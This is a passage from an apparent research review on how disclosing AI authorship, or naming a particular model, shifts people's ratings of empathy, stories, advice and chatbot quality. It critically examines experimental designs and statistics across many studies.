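When the labels were true, recipients felt about as heard by Bing Chat as by a person, because the advantage of Bing Chat's writing and the disadvantage of its AI label almost cancelled out.

Attitudes toward Bing Chat made a large difference. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 3 is very positive, the course notes' regression gives

label effect on feeling heard = 0.90 − 0.41 × attitude

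Someone neutral about Bing Chat would feel 0.90 points less heard under the AI label, while someone who rated it +2 would hardly react to the label. The researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so other differences between fans and skeptics could explain part of this gap.

Yin and colleagues also examined why the chatbot's replies worked better. Bing Chat and the human responders both estimated how strongly each recipient felt six emotions, and the researchers compared these estimates with the recipient's own ratings. For the 221 recipients with estimates from both, Bing Chat's estimates of sadness were off by an average of 1.25 points and the human responders' by 1.58. In a follow-up study, outside raters found that the chatbot concentrated on emotional support, while people offered more practical suggestions. However, the human responders were participants with no special training,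 so the chatbot's lead may be weak evidence of how it compares with a good listener.

### When readers suspect AI help

Rubin and colleagues (2025) later found the label effect again on a much larger scale, in the nine studies with 6,282 people reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. AI wrote every reply to the participants' emotional situations, but the researchers labeled some replies as human. Participants rated the replies labeled as human as more empathetic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The effect held when the researchers changed the length of the replies, the delay before they arrived and the language model. It came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about them.

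Some people who received replies labeled as human suspected that the writer had used AI, and the more AI help they suspected, the less empathetic and supportive they found the reply. Anat Perry, one of the researchers, sees this as a hidden drawback of AI writing. In British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, she warns that messages may stop seeming sincere as people begin to assume that AI wrote all of them.

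The finding about suspicion is weaker evidence than the label effect, because Rubin and colleagues measured suspicion but did not assign it. Readers who find a reply cold or generic may suspect for that reason that AI helped to write it, so the low rating would cause the suspicion. The medical-advice experiments do support Perry's reading, because Reis and colleagues randomly assigned which readers were told that AI had helped, and this information still lowered empathy ratings.

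The same uncertainty affects studies in which raters guess the author without a label. Healio (2025) reports on an experiment by Hatch and colleagues, in which people read replies to 18 therapy scenarios. They correctly identified 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 51.2% of ChatGPT's, hardly better than chance. They rated ChatGPT's replies much higher (d = 1.63), yet responded more positively to replies they believed a therapist had written. Licensed clinicians showed the same pattern in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, a comparison of psychological advice. In both studies, raters may have preferred a reply because they thought a professional wrote it, or attributed it to a professional because they liked it.

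### Outside raters and crisis responders

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments, run between September 2023 and May 2024, in which 556 people judged replies written to somebody else. Each participant read short first-person accounts of good or bad experiences and, for each one, compared a reply from GPT-4 with a reply from a person.

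For the first two experiments, ten people from Prolific wrote the human replies, and the researchers kept those of the five they ranked as most compassionate. For the last two, five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the replies.

Raters scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected the emotions in the account, how compassionate it was and how impersonal it was (with the last score reversed). They then chose the reply that better addressed the experience. In the second and third experiments, the researchers randomly assigned raters to a blind or an open-label condition.

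| Human writers | Raters | AI's lead in compassion, blind | AI's lead in compassion, open-label | Chose AI, blind | Chose AI, open-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected Prolific participants | 197 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 68% | 57% |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 247 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 74% | 62% |

True labels removed more than half of GPT-4's lead in compassion but did not reverse it. The share of raters who chose GPT-4 fell by the equivalent of about 82 Elo points in the second experiment and 97 in the third. These losses are between those in Haverals and Martin's style experiment and those in Zhu and colleagues' three tasks. The experiments did not include swapped labels, so the drop may again combine an AI penalty with a bonus for human authors.

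In the fourth experiment, all 58 participants saw true labels and also answered new questions about understanding, validation and care. GPT-4 led on all three, with its largest lead on care (3.24 against 2.69). The questions were about what a reply did, such as expressing emotion or offering support, so raters could score a machine's reply highly without believing the machine cared.

The "expert humans" were crisis-line volunteers trained for telephone calls, in which they can hear the caller and ask questions, but the experiment had them write a single reply to a short text. In an additional analysis, raters found their replies no more compassionate than those of the selected Prolific participants. GPT-4 wrote replies that raters found more compassionate than the volunteers' replies, but the experiment did not test whether it would do better on a crisis line.

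### Therapy transcripts before and after disclosure

Disclosure did reverse the ranking in an experiment by Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, 84 graduate students of clinical psychology in their early to mid-twenties read three excerpts from real therapy sessions and three that a customized version of ChatGPT 4 had generated. They rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 on empathy, professionalism and factual correctness, in three phases:

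1. In the blind phase, the AI excerpts scored higher on all three qualities.
2. In the swapped-label phase, the students gave higher ratings to the excerpts labeled human, which AI had written.
3. In the open-label phase, the real therapists' excerpts scored higher on all three qualities.

The students therefore rated the AI text higher until they learned which text it was. This fits the other experiments, but the design can't show how much of the reversal the labels caused. All the students went through the phases in the same order, so by the third they had judged the material twice and had just learned that the researchers had misled them. Some may have rated the AI text lower because they resented being fooled or wanted to correct their earlier ratings. Using a separate group for each condition, as in Haverals and Martin's experiment, would have avoided this problem.

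An earlier study by the same group, *Revealing the source* (Jain, Pareek and Carlbring, 2024), has a similar weakness. In it, 140 people rated mental health replies from ChatGPT and from human professionals without knowing the source, and ChatGPT's scored higher on authenticity, professionalism and practicality. Six months later, 111 of them rated the replies again with the sources shown. Ratings of the human replies rose by 0.42 to 0.57 standard deviations, while those of the AI replies hardly changed. Disclosure seems to have raised ratings of the human replies rather than lowered those of the AI replies, the same pattern as in Zhang and Gosline's advertising experiment. But no group rated the replies twice without disclosure, so we don't know how much the ratings would have changed over six months without it.

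### Rating a reply and choosing who writes it

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided who received which reply. Outside the laboratory, people usually choose for themselves whether to turn to a person or a chatbot. Wenger and colleagues studied this choice in four experiments and found that people preferred to hear from a person, even though they rated the AI replies higher.

In the first experiment, participants imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. For each one, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI", then read and rated a reply that really came from that source. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies in the first, second and fourth experiments. The third used situations and replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues. In the fourth, people described six of their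 own experiences, chose a source for each, and later received real replies to up to two of them.

| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose human | AI's lead in ratings (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 (Prolific) | Five undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 196 (students) | Five undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 195 (students) | Selected Prolific participants and crisis-line volunteers | 62.1% | 0.21 |
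| 148 (Prolific) | Prolific participants, answering the person's own experience | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The first row averages ratings on six questions, including whether the reply was empathetic and whether it made the reader feel cared for. The other rows average ratings on three questions about feeling comforted, cared for and validated.

People had only a modest preference for human replies. In the first and fourth experiments, about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. The AI's lead fell from more than 0.8 points to 0.21 when the human replies came from people selected or trained for empathy.

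Unlike the choices, the ratings are open to selection bias, because participants rated only the replies they had asked for. Nobody knows how they would have rated an AI reply when they wanted a human one. They may have turned to AI for problems they thought it could handle and saved the hardest ones for people, which would make the AI replies look better. Participants who never chose AI rated no AI replies, and in the fourth experiment only 119 people rated both an AI reply and a human one. The pattern that Wenger and colleagues call a paradox may partly result from this selection.

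Rubin and colleagues also found that people consistently chose human interaction when they wanted emotional engagement. Some were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI* describes a survey in which 201 adults significantly preferred psychotherapy without AI assistance, whether face to face or by text.

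People can choose a human over an AI and still rate the AI's replies higher. Someone may want a friend's clumsy message more than a chatbot's polished one, yet think the chatbot's is better written. Wenger and colleagues note that the preference for humans may not be specific to empathy, because people also avoid AI advice on other subjects.

### Whether the label is relevant information

Perry and others argue that people have good reason to value the same words less when a machine wrote them. Empathy takes effort, so a person who offers it shows that the recipient matters to them. A chatbot's sympathy doesn't show this. *Why your brain doesn't trust robot hugs* (2026), a blog post on Perry's 2026 article *Empathy as a predictive signal*, describes the missing information as where you stand in someone else's social world. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) similarly argue that people see AI as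 unable to feel or care, and that these qualities make support effective. On this view, someone who feels less cared for after learning that an AI wrote the reply has understood the situation correctly.

The counter-argument is that researchers often asked participants to rate the text, which was the same whatever source they were told it had. Inzlicht and Cameron, who have defended empathic AI, also argue that what matters is whether recipients feel comforted and understood, whatever the source. Chatbots don't tire of other people's problems, and they are available to people who have nobody else to ask.

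The two sides are partly talking about different questions, as a comparison of what the researchers asked makes clear.

| Experiment | Who answered | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Recipients | Did the reply accurately capture what you said? | AI label lowered ratings by 0.32 |
| Yin and colleagues | Recipients | Did it make you feel understood, accepted, cared for? | AI label lowered ratings by 0.68 |
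| Yin and colleagues | Recipients | How connected do you feel to the responder? | AI label lowered ratings by 0.93 |
| Rubin and colleagues | Recipients | How empathetic and supportive was the reply, and how did it make you feel? | AI label lowered ratings |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues | Outside raters | Was this reply to someone else compassionate? | True labels more than halved AI's lead |
| Pareek and Jain | Psychology students | Was this excerpt empathetic, professional, correct? | True labels reversed AI's lead |
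| Wenger and colleagues | Recipients | Was the reply you chose empathetic, and did it comfort you? | AI rated higher |
| Wenger and colleagues | Recipients | Who should reply to you? | Human chosen 57–62% of the time |

The three results from Yin and colleagues are the most useful because the same people answered all three questions about the same reply. As Perry's argument predicts, the AI label had the largest effect on connection, which requires someone to connect with, and the smallest on accuracy, which depends on the words. The order is the same when the effects are measured in standard deviations, at about 0.56 for connection, 0.49 for feeling heard and 0.22 for accuracy.

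But whether the writer cares doesn't explain why the AI label lowered accuracy ratings. The recipients knew what they had said, and a summary of it is as accurate from a chatbot as from a person. Outside readers' ratings are also hard to justify by the writer's care, since nobody was offering them any. So some of the label's effect seems to come from people's feelings about the source influencing how they judge the words. The compassion score in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments can't show how much, because it averages a question about the text (whether it reflected the emotions) with one that readers might reasonably answer by thinking of the author (whether it was impersonal).

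One problem for the argument from effort is that participants in all four of Wenger and colleagues' experiments knew which replies came from AI and still rated them as more effortful than the human ones. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or simply judged how much work seemed to have gone into the reply. Effort still counted for more when a person had written the reply. In the second experiment, each extra point of perceived effort went with 1.00 extra points of empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies. People seem to value human effort, but they don't see much of it in the average stranger's message.

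## Why a label changes a rating, and why the effect varies

Across experiments so far, the label effect has varied more in size than in direction. Labels changed a third of all choices in Zhu and colleagues' paragraph task but hardly changed how persuasive Gallegos and colleagues' policy messages were. Such variation is normal in research on attitudes to AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from 72 articles published between 2002 and 2023, with 76,142 participants. The articles cover people's responses to AI in areas such as health care, finance and entertainment. On average, people responded slightly less favorably to AI than to a human alternative (d = −0.21, 95% interval −0.29 to −0.14).

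That interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average, but a single study may have a very different effect. The true effects vary around the average with a standard deviation of about 0.50, and the average itself has a standard error of 0.038. The range that should contain the true effect of a new, similar study is therefore

−0.21 ± 1.97 × √(0.50² + 0.038²), or about −1.20 to 0.78

The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would be expected to fall, runs from a very large penalty for AI to a large advantage. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favor AI. A larger sample would not remove this variation, because it only makes a study's estimate more precise for its own texts, labels and questions. One experiment that finds a penalty of 0.5 and another that finds no penalty may both be right.

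More than half of the variation in true effects (56%) is between results from the same article. The same team, often using the same materials, gets quite different effects when it changes the experiment or the question. In Yin and colleagues' empathy experiment, for example, the AI label lowered feelings of connection much more than ratings of accuracy.

The average of −0.21 is a poor estimate of the AI penalty for text because almost half of the effects concern algorithms, which may make forecasts or recommendations rather than write, and most of the research predates ChatGPT. Wording also matters. People responded far more negatively to robots (−0.83) than to AI described as algorithms, assistants or systems (−0.17 to −0.24).

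Zehnle and colleagues also report that resistance to AI has faded, from −0.42 in articles from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 on. For judgments of competence and performance, the recent average is practically zero. But several experiments from 2024 to 2026 still found lower ratings under an AI label, so the trend may not hold for writing. They also conclude that effects shrink in more realistic experiments, though some of the evidence is weak. Effects were smaller when participants had something at stake (−0.16 against −0.22) or when researchers measured behavior (−0.14 against −0.23), but both differences could be due to chance.

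### A rating as a weighted average

A simple model can show why one label has such different effects. Suppose a reader combines what they find in the text with what the label led them to expect:

rating = *w* × evidence in the text + (1 − *w*) × expectation set by the label

Here *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much the reader relies on the text. Suppose the text deserves a 5, and the reader expects a 5 from a human author and a 4 from an AI system. With *w* = 0.8, the ratings are 5.0 under the human label and 4.8 under the AI label, a gap of 0.2. With *w* = 0.5, they are 5.0 and 4.5, a gap of 0.5. The text contributes the same amount under both labels, so it drops out of the difference:

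label effect = (1 − *w*) × (expectation for a human − expectation for AI)

The weight depends on how much the reader can learn by reading. The standard rule for combining two uncertain estimates gives each a weight according to its precision. If V(label) is the variance of the reader's uncertainty before reading, and V(text) is the variance of the error in judging the text itself, then

*w* = V(label) / (V(label) + V(text))

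*w* is 0.8 when the variance of the error in judging the text is a quarter of the prior variance, and 0.5 when the two variances are equal. The harder a text is to judge, the larger V(text) is and the more the label matters.

The other factor is the gap between the two expectations, which depends on which human and which AI the reader has in mind. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of −0.27 when the human alternative was an expert and 0.01 when it was not. This fits the difference between the results of Reis and colleagues, where the human author was a physician, and those of Rae, where the human authors were unknown writers. Under the model, a reader who expects more from AI than from a person would rate a text higher when it is labeled as AI-written.

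A label can also change *w*. The warning on Chinese science posts may have done this, since a lower expectation alone can't explain why ratings of true and false posts both moved toward the middle of the scale.

### Whether labels matter most when quality is hard to judge

The model predicts that labels will affect ratings most when readers can learn least from the text. Some evidence fits this. In Zhu and colleagues' study, labels strongly affected workers' judgments of paired paragraphs that differed only in wording. Haverals and Martin report that participants took 115.7 seconds to reach a verdict without labels and about 90 seconds with them, as we would expect if the label replaced some of the evidence in the text. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, students rated the wording of exam questions, which they could easily check, and the label "ChatGPT-generated"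 lowered their ratings only slightly. But most students gave scores of 6 or 7 out of 7, so a larger difference might not have been visible.

Direct comparisons of subjective and objective tasks are less convincing. In the meta-analysis, the average effect was −0.26 for subjective tasks and −0.19 for objective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). Haverals and Martin discuss three styles, ranging from a checkable rule to open interpretation. For each, the table shows how much more often judges chose GPT-4's version when it was labeled as human-written.

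| Style | What the judge has to assess | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipogram | Whether the text avoids the letter "e" | −20.5 points | +35.0 points |
| Cockney | Whether the dialect sounds authentic | +11.6 points | +66.7 points |
| Science fiction | Whether the text suits the genre | −6.8 points | +38.4 points |

The changes don't grow from the top row to the bottom for either group, though they should if difficulty drove the label effect. The human figures are mostly noise because so few people judged each style. The models' changes are harder to justify, because counting letters would have shown whether the lipogram followed its rule.

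In *Where does the bias begin?*, a study of visual art, viewers encouraged to look for deeper meaning rated artworks 5.24 under a human label and 4.79 under an AI label. This gap of 0.45 was about four times the gap of 0.11 among viewers who processed the works more automatically. The result contradicts the simplest version of the model, in which closer attention gives viewers more evidence and shrinks the label's effect. Perhaps people who search for meaning ask what the artist intended, and the label changes their answer.

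Difficulty therefore probably explains part of the variation, but the evidence is weak. A better experiment would show everyone the same labeled texts and give a random half of the raters something to help them judge, such as an answer key.

### Effort, authenticity, criteria and attitudes

The model doesn't explain why a reader would expect less of AI text. Researchers have proposed four main explanations.

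People may value a text partly for the work behind it, and an AI label lowers their estimate of that work. In *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, the label lowered perceived effort by about 0.7 points, with no clear difference between entertaining and more meaningful content. Whether these beliefs change ratings is less certain. In Todasco and Cesare's study, an AI label cut estimated writing time to about a twentieth, yet the ratings hardly moved. If effort counted for much with these readers, the ratings should have changed visibly.

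Raj and colleagues favor authenticity as the explanation for the lower ratings of their stories. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants who learned that ChatGPT had written a piece of advice also found it less authentic than those who were told that another online worker had written it. But they rated it as less effective and lower in quality too, so the ratings don't show whether authenticity dropped first. "Authentic" may also mean little more than "written by a person", in which case a low authenticity rating would only repeat the label.

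A label could also change the standard that readers apply, so that a feature counts as a strength in a human text and a flaw in an AI text. Haverals and Martin found such reversals in the explanations of model judges. When a model switched its choice, at least one of its arguments also switched sides in 96% of cases, compared with about 1% when it kept its choice. However, explanations written after the choice would show this pattern anyway, and the human participants gave no reasons for their choices.

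Some evidence suggests that a label changes how people read a text. Haverals and Martin describe a 1991 experiment in which Gibbs, Kushner and Mills credited the same metaphors to a famous poet or to a computer program. Readers found the metaphors more meaningful, understood them faster and thought of richer interpretations when they were credited to the poet. Later experiments on LLM text confirm the lower ratings for text credited to a machine, but not the difference in speed. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, 132 of 929 comments on the disclosure complained of an awkward or mechanical style. One participant wrote that the text now felt "more mechanical", although its wording had not changed.

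Such comments may still be excuses for a lower score. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) raises this objection to most research on labels, since a rating given after reading can't distinguish a change in what people perceive from a change in what they are willing to say.

Of the explanations, attitudes to AI are the most clearly linked to differences between people. They predicted how Todasco and Cesare's readers and Yin and colleagues' recipients responded to the label. In the model, people's attitudes to AI determine what they expect from it, so a label could lower one person's rating, raise another's and leave the average unchanged.

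How much people know about AI predicts their reaction to a label less reliably than how much they like AI. The Japanese disclosure study found that an author's likability fell as the stated share of AI text rose, but about 20% less steeply among people who scored one standard deviation above average on their ability to recognize AI. *AI-Generated Content Disclosure and Prolonged Short-Video Engagement* found the opposite among young TikTok users. Disclosure reduced trust more among those with higher AI literacy, and its effect on perceived risk rose from 0.27 among people with low literacy to 0.68 among those with high literacy. People who know AI well may find its use unremarkable, or they may be more aware of its faults.

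Information people receive just before reading can also change a label's effect. In mid-2024, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* tested a news article about universal basic income on a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. Half saw a line at the end crediting the article to ChatGPT, which lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. The label lowered ratings less among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, although the researchers had expected the opposite. One possible reason is that the explanation led people to suspect AI even when they saw no label, so the label made less difference.

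### Why mediation analysis doesn't settle the matter

Most of the evidence for effort and authenticity as causes comes from mediation analysis, which Raj and colleagues used to trace the AI penalty through authenticity. Todasco and Cesare's data show how it can mislead. They estimated how much of the label's effect on enjoyment passed through perceived writing time, separately for each story. The total effect is the sum of this indirect part and a direct part that covers everything else:

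total effect = (label's effect on time × time's association with enjoyment) + direct effect

The table compares the AI label with the human label. Time is on a log scale, so −2.476 means the AI label cut the estimated time to about a twelfth.

| Story | Effect on time | Association with enjoyment | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Endless Summer* | −2.476 | 0.401 | −0.993 | +1.106 | +0.11 |
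| *Firefly Summer* | −3.675 | 0.165 | −0.608 | +0.053 | −0.56 |

Readers enjoyed *The Endless Summer* about equally under both labels. Yet the 95% intervals for both indirect effects exclude zero, so a paper could report that AI labels reduce enjoyment "through perceived effort". Taken literally, the estimates mean that the AI label lowered enjoyment of that story by a full point because readers thought less effort went into it, and raised enjoyment by 1.1 points for unknown reasons.

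It is more likely that enjoyment influenced the time estimates. If people assume that the author spent longer on a story they like, enjoyment and estimated time will rise together among readers who saw the same label, even if writing time has no effect on enjoyment. The AI label lowers the time estimates, and multiplying that negative effect by the positive association gives a negative indirect effect that does not exist. When the total effect is near zero, the direct effect must be positive to offset the indirect one.

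To test whether effort matters, researchers would have to vary readers' beliefs about it directly, for example by telling some readers that an AI story took ten minutes and others that its author revised it over several weeks. Todasco and Cesare recommend such experiments. Authenticity is harder to vary without also changing what readers believe about the author.

### Whether the author's identity matters

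An AI label might lower ratings more for some writers than for others. In *Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 1,970 people read the same human-written health news article and rated its trustworthiness, comprehensiveness, quality and shareability from 1 to 7. An author biography with a photo presented the writer as Asian, Black or White and as a man, a woman or a non-binary person. Half of the versions also included a note that AI tools had assisted with the article. Each person saw only one of the 18 versions, because people who rated several articles in a pilot quickly realized that the study was about bias.

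The disclosure lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points (p = 0.021), with no significant difference between authors of different races or genders. The absence of a difference is weaker evidence than it sounds. The p-value implies that the penalty was about 2.3 times its standard error. Each race made up only a third of the sample, and comparing the penalties of two such groups multiplies the standard error by √6, or about 2.45. The margin of error for that comparison is therefore

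1.96 × 2.45 / 2.31 ≈ 2.1 times the average penalty

Even if the penalty for Black authors had been double that for White authors, the study would not have reliably detected the difference. Also, only 52.7% of participants correctly recalled the author's race, the author's gender and whether there was a disclosure.

Cheong and colleagues gave the same task to two language models, whose ratings did vary with the author's race or gender. When the article did not disclose AI assistance, GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors 0.137 points higher than Asian authors, and Qwen2.5-7B rated women 0.133 points higher than men. These differences largely disappeared when the article disclosed AI assistance. Each model gave 1,260 ratings, but all were of one article, so the pattern might not hold for others.

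Readers' attitudes to AI may matter more than their demographics, though the experiment that suggests this didn't test labels. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while extracting emissions data from company reports, and their attitudes to AI predicted their success better than their demographics did.

### Impressions before and after disclosure

A text's purpose seems to matter more than its stated author. The Japanese disclosure study used 18 texts with six purposes, including encyclopedia entries, political speeches, fiction and letters to friends. GPT-4o wrote all of them. The 261 participants rated the fictitious author before and after being told that AI had generated or edited between 0% and 100% of the text.

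The paper reports changes summed over several questions, which makes them look larger than they are. The table converts them to points per question on a seven-point scale, for a text with a stated AI share of 50%. The conversion assumes that the analysis measured the AI share in standard deviations, because only that reading fits the reported variances.

| Rating of the author | Descriptive text | Personal message |
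|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | −0.78 | −1.11 |
| Caring | −0.41 | −0.92 |
| Competence | −0.64 | −0.34 |
| Likability | −0.57 | −1.12 |

Readers thought much less of someone who used AI for a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in the hospital than of someone who used it for an encyclopedia entry, except when rating competence. The paper claims that AI use "boosted" perceived competence in personal messages, but the coefficients show only that competence fell less for those messages than for encyclopedia entries.

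The amount of AI use also affected ratings. On the fitted line for descriptive text, trustworthiness barely changes at 0% AI (+0.07) and falls by 1.63 points at 100%. The result at 0% suggests that asking people twice did little to change their answers, though it isn't a perfect control because some readers gave the author extra credit for writing without AI.

### When a label effect is an error

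Changing a rating because of the source is a mistake only when the source isn't part of what the rater is judging, so label effects aren't always biases, though they are often called that.

Some qualities of a text clearly don't depend on who wrote it. Grammar is one, so Li and colleagues' raters made an error when they marked down a story's grammar after learning about ChatGPT's role. The quality of a summary of the reader's own words doesn't depend on the writer either, nor does the logic of an argument that the rater can follow.

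A label sometimes clearly gives raters relevant information. A person who receives an apology wants to know whether the sender means it, and can't tell from the letter's wording. One participant in the Japanese study doubted the sincerity of an apology letter with even a little AI text. The participants were also rating the author rather than the text, so how the author worked was relevant.

Some qualities fall between these cases because they belong to the text but the rater can't check them, such as whether medical advice is correct. Here the source is evidence, and relying on it is reasonable if the rater's expectations of it are accurate. In the study by Reis and colleagues, participants who saw the AI label didn't know that a physician had revised the answers, so their lower ratings were undeserved, though the same caution might be sensible with unchecked chatbot advice. In the pairwise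 experiments, raters who didn't know the source rated AI text at least as highly as human text, so a reader who expected AI text to be worse would have made worse judgments by relying on the label.

Literature is harder to classify, because critics disagree about whether a work should be judged apart from its author. Haverals and Martin contrast Roland Barthes's essay "The Death of the Author", which holds that authorship should not matter to interpretation, with research showing that readers routinely infer what an author intended. Someone who values a poem as the record of a person's experience has a reason to enjoy it less when they learn that nobody had the experience, but this reason doesn't apply to someone asked only whether the poem rhymes.

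Many rating tasks don't specify what raters should judge. If the question is "Which answer is better?", one rater may compare the words and another may consider which author is likely to be right, and both can reasonably think they followed the instructions.

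## When raters are told which model they are using

A model's name may also influence raters. Someone who has read that GPT-5 is far better than GPT-3.5 may expect more from an answer labeled GPT-5 and could therefore rate it higher. This effect would matter most on interfaces that show the model's name.

### The same model under better and worse descriptions

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested something close to this with 162 American workers from Prolific. Half worked with an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5) and half with an Anthropic model (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4). Before starting, each person saw a page introducing the model. The researchers paired every model with every page in its family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. They call users "oversold" if the page described a better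 model than the one they were using, "undersold" if it described a worse one, and "matched" if it was accurate. Each group had 54 people.

Besides the model's name, the page listed its release year, its knowledge cutoff, and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to those of the other models in the family. The reasoning and creativity scores came from LMArena's public rankings. Participants had to pass a short check on the page before they could continue. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a detailed capability description, and we can't tell how much of that effect the name alone would have produced.

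Participants then completed three tasks with the model: reproducing a target picture, writing a message applying for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of letters such as CRTW. The best submission for each task earned a $10 bonus. Participants filled in two questionnaires before and after the tasks, rating how useful and easy to use the model was (from 1 to 5) and how intelligent it seemed (from 1 to 7). The table shows the average ratings before use.

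| Group | Useful and easy to use (1–5) | Intelligent (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gap between oversold and undersold users was 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness (p = 0.029) and 0.66 for intelligence (p = 0.0009). The researchers did not correct these p-values for their six comparisons (three pairs of groups on two questionnaires). Multiplying by six, the strictest common correction, gives 0.17 and 0.005, so the intelligence gap remains significant but the usefulness gap could be chance. Morabito and colleagues argue that finding the same pattern on both questionnaires protects against false positives, but that protection is limited because the same people filled in both in one sitting.

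Most of the gap in intelligence ratings came from underselling. Undersold users rated the model 0.54 points below matched users, while oversold users rated it 0.13 points above them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The flattering page may have added little because participants already thought highly of ChatGPT and Claude.

The paper is inconsistent about when participants gave these first ratings. The first questionnaires come before the introductory page in its description of the procedure, but the results section presents the ratings as a reaction to that page. The second version is more plausible, because random assignment alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one in the intelligence ratings.

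### What remained after use

After the tasks, undersold users raised their ratings, oversold users lowered theirs, and matched users lowered theirs slightly. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed but did not close. For each questionnaire,

gap after use = gap before use − (undersold group's rise + oversold group's fall)

The paper charts how ratings rose and fell, but it does not report each group's average rating after use or test whether the remaining gap differs from zero. Its central claim, that the description still influences people who have used the model, is therefore less well supported than the gap before use.

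The groups also used models of different quality, because nobody can be oversold the best model in a family or undersold the weakest. Two-thirds of the oversold users had the weakest model and none had the strongest, while two-thirds of the undersold users had the strongest and none had the weakest. If people had rated only what they used, the undersold group should have given higher ratings. Any remaining gap in favor of oversold users would therefore be stronger evidence of a lasting effect than it looks. But the narrowing of the gap is harder to interpret, because it could come from real differences between the models as well as from people forgetting or discounting the page.

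One of the paper's analyses does hold the real model constant. In it, the more a page overstated how good the model was, the more ratings fell. But people who start with higher ratings have more room to drop, so this result doesn't show where their ratings ended up.

The same problem affects the findings about behavior. In the letter task, oversold users sent more and shorter messages, with shorter gaps between them, and their submissions stayed closer to the model's wording (0.32 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for undersold users). Undersold users wrote longer messages that built more on the model's suggestions. The description may have changed how people worked, but oversold users may have kept asking for another attempt because a weak model kept giving them poor phrases.

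### Whether output quality followed only the real model

GPT-5 scored the submissions from 1 to 5. Scores rose by 0.44 standard deviations for each step up in model quality (p = 0.0006). The description had no significant effect on scores (0.14 standard deviations for each step from undersold to matched to oversold, p = 0.276).

The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.13, so

95% interval ≈ 0.14 ± 1.97 × 0.13, or about −0.1 to 0.4 per step

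Oversold and undersold users are two steps apart, so the difference between them could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8 standard deviations. The study shows that the real model mattered, but it can't rule out that a flattering description of the model also improved the work.

GPT-5 was a noisy judge of this work. Members of the research team's lab scored 54 submissions per task without knowing the model or the description. Any two of them agreed only modestly, with an average rank correlation of 0.298, and GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.301 with the average of three raters. Morabito and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But an average of three raters contains less noise than one rater, so it is easier to agree with. If all raters agreed equally well with each other, a fourth person's scores should correlate with that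 average at about

0.298 × √3 / √(1 + 2 × 0.298) ≈ 0.41

GPT-5 fell short of that, and it agreed with the raters much more closely on work produced with Claude models (0.483) than on work produced with models from its own family (0.179).

This noise weakens the claim in the paper's title. Submission scores did not predict how much a user's opinion of the model changed, but noise in the scores would hide part of any relationship with quality. A feeling that the model had met expectations did predict the change well (standardized coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two questionnaires). That is not surprising, because a change in opinion since the start is almost the same thing as a judgment about whether the model met expectations.

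### From one described model to a public leaderboard

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards, arguing that the votes behind them reflect expectations at least as much as the models themselves. The experiment doesn't support this directly, because each participant rated a single model under a stated identity and nobody compared two answers. Chatbot Arena's ranking uses blind votes, and according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the site discards votes in which a model has revealed its identity. "At least as much" would also require comparing how far the real model and the page each moved the final ratings, which their paper doesn't report.

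The results apply more naturally to ratings collected inside a named product, such as a satisfaction survey after a company introduces a chatbot to its staff. For such ratings, the paper's advice to hide the model's identity, or to measure expectations beforehand and adjust for them, is sensible.

The experiment has other limits. All participants did the tasks in the same order, so the differences may have been larger in the letter task either because it was open-ended or because people had already spent time with the model. The study lasted one session, so it can't show whether a description still matters after a month of daily use. Every page compared models from the same company, so no participant used a GPT model while believing it was Claude.

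### Earlier studies of AI descriptions

The idea that a description can change how people experience an AI system predates this experiment. Researchers often call this change a placebo effect, after the improvement some patients feel when they take a pill with no active ingredient.

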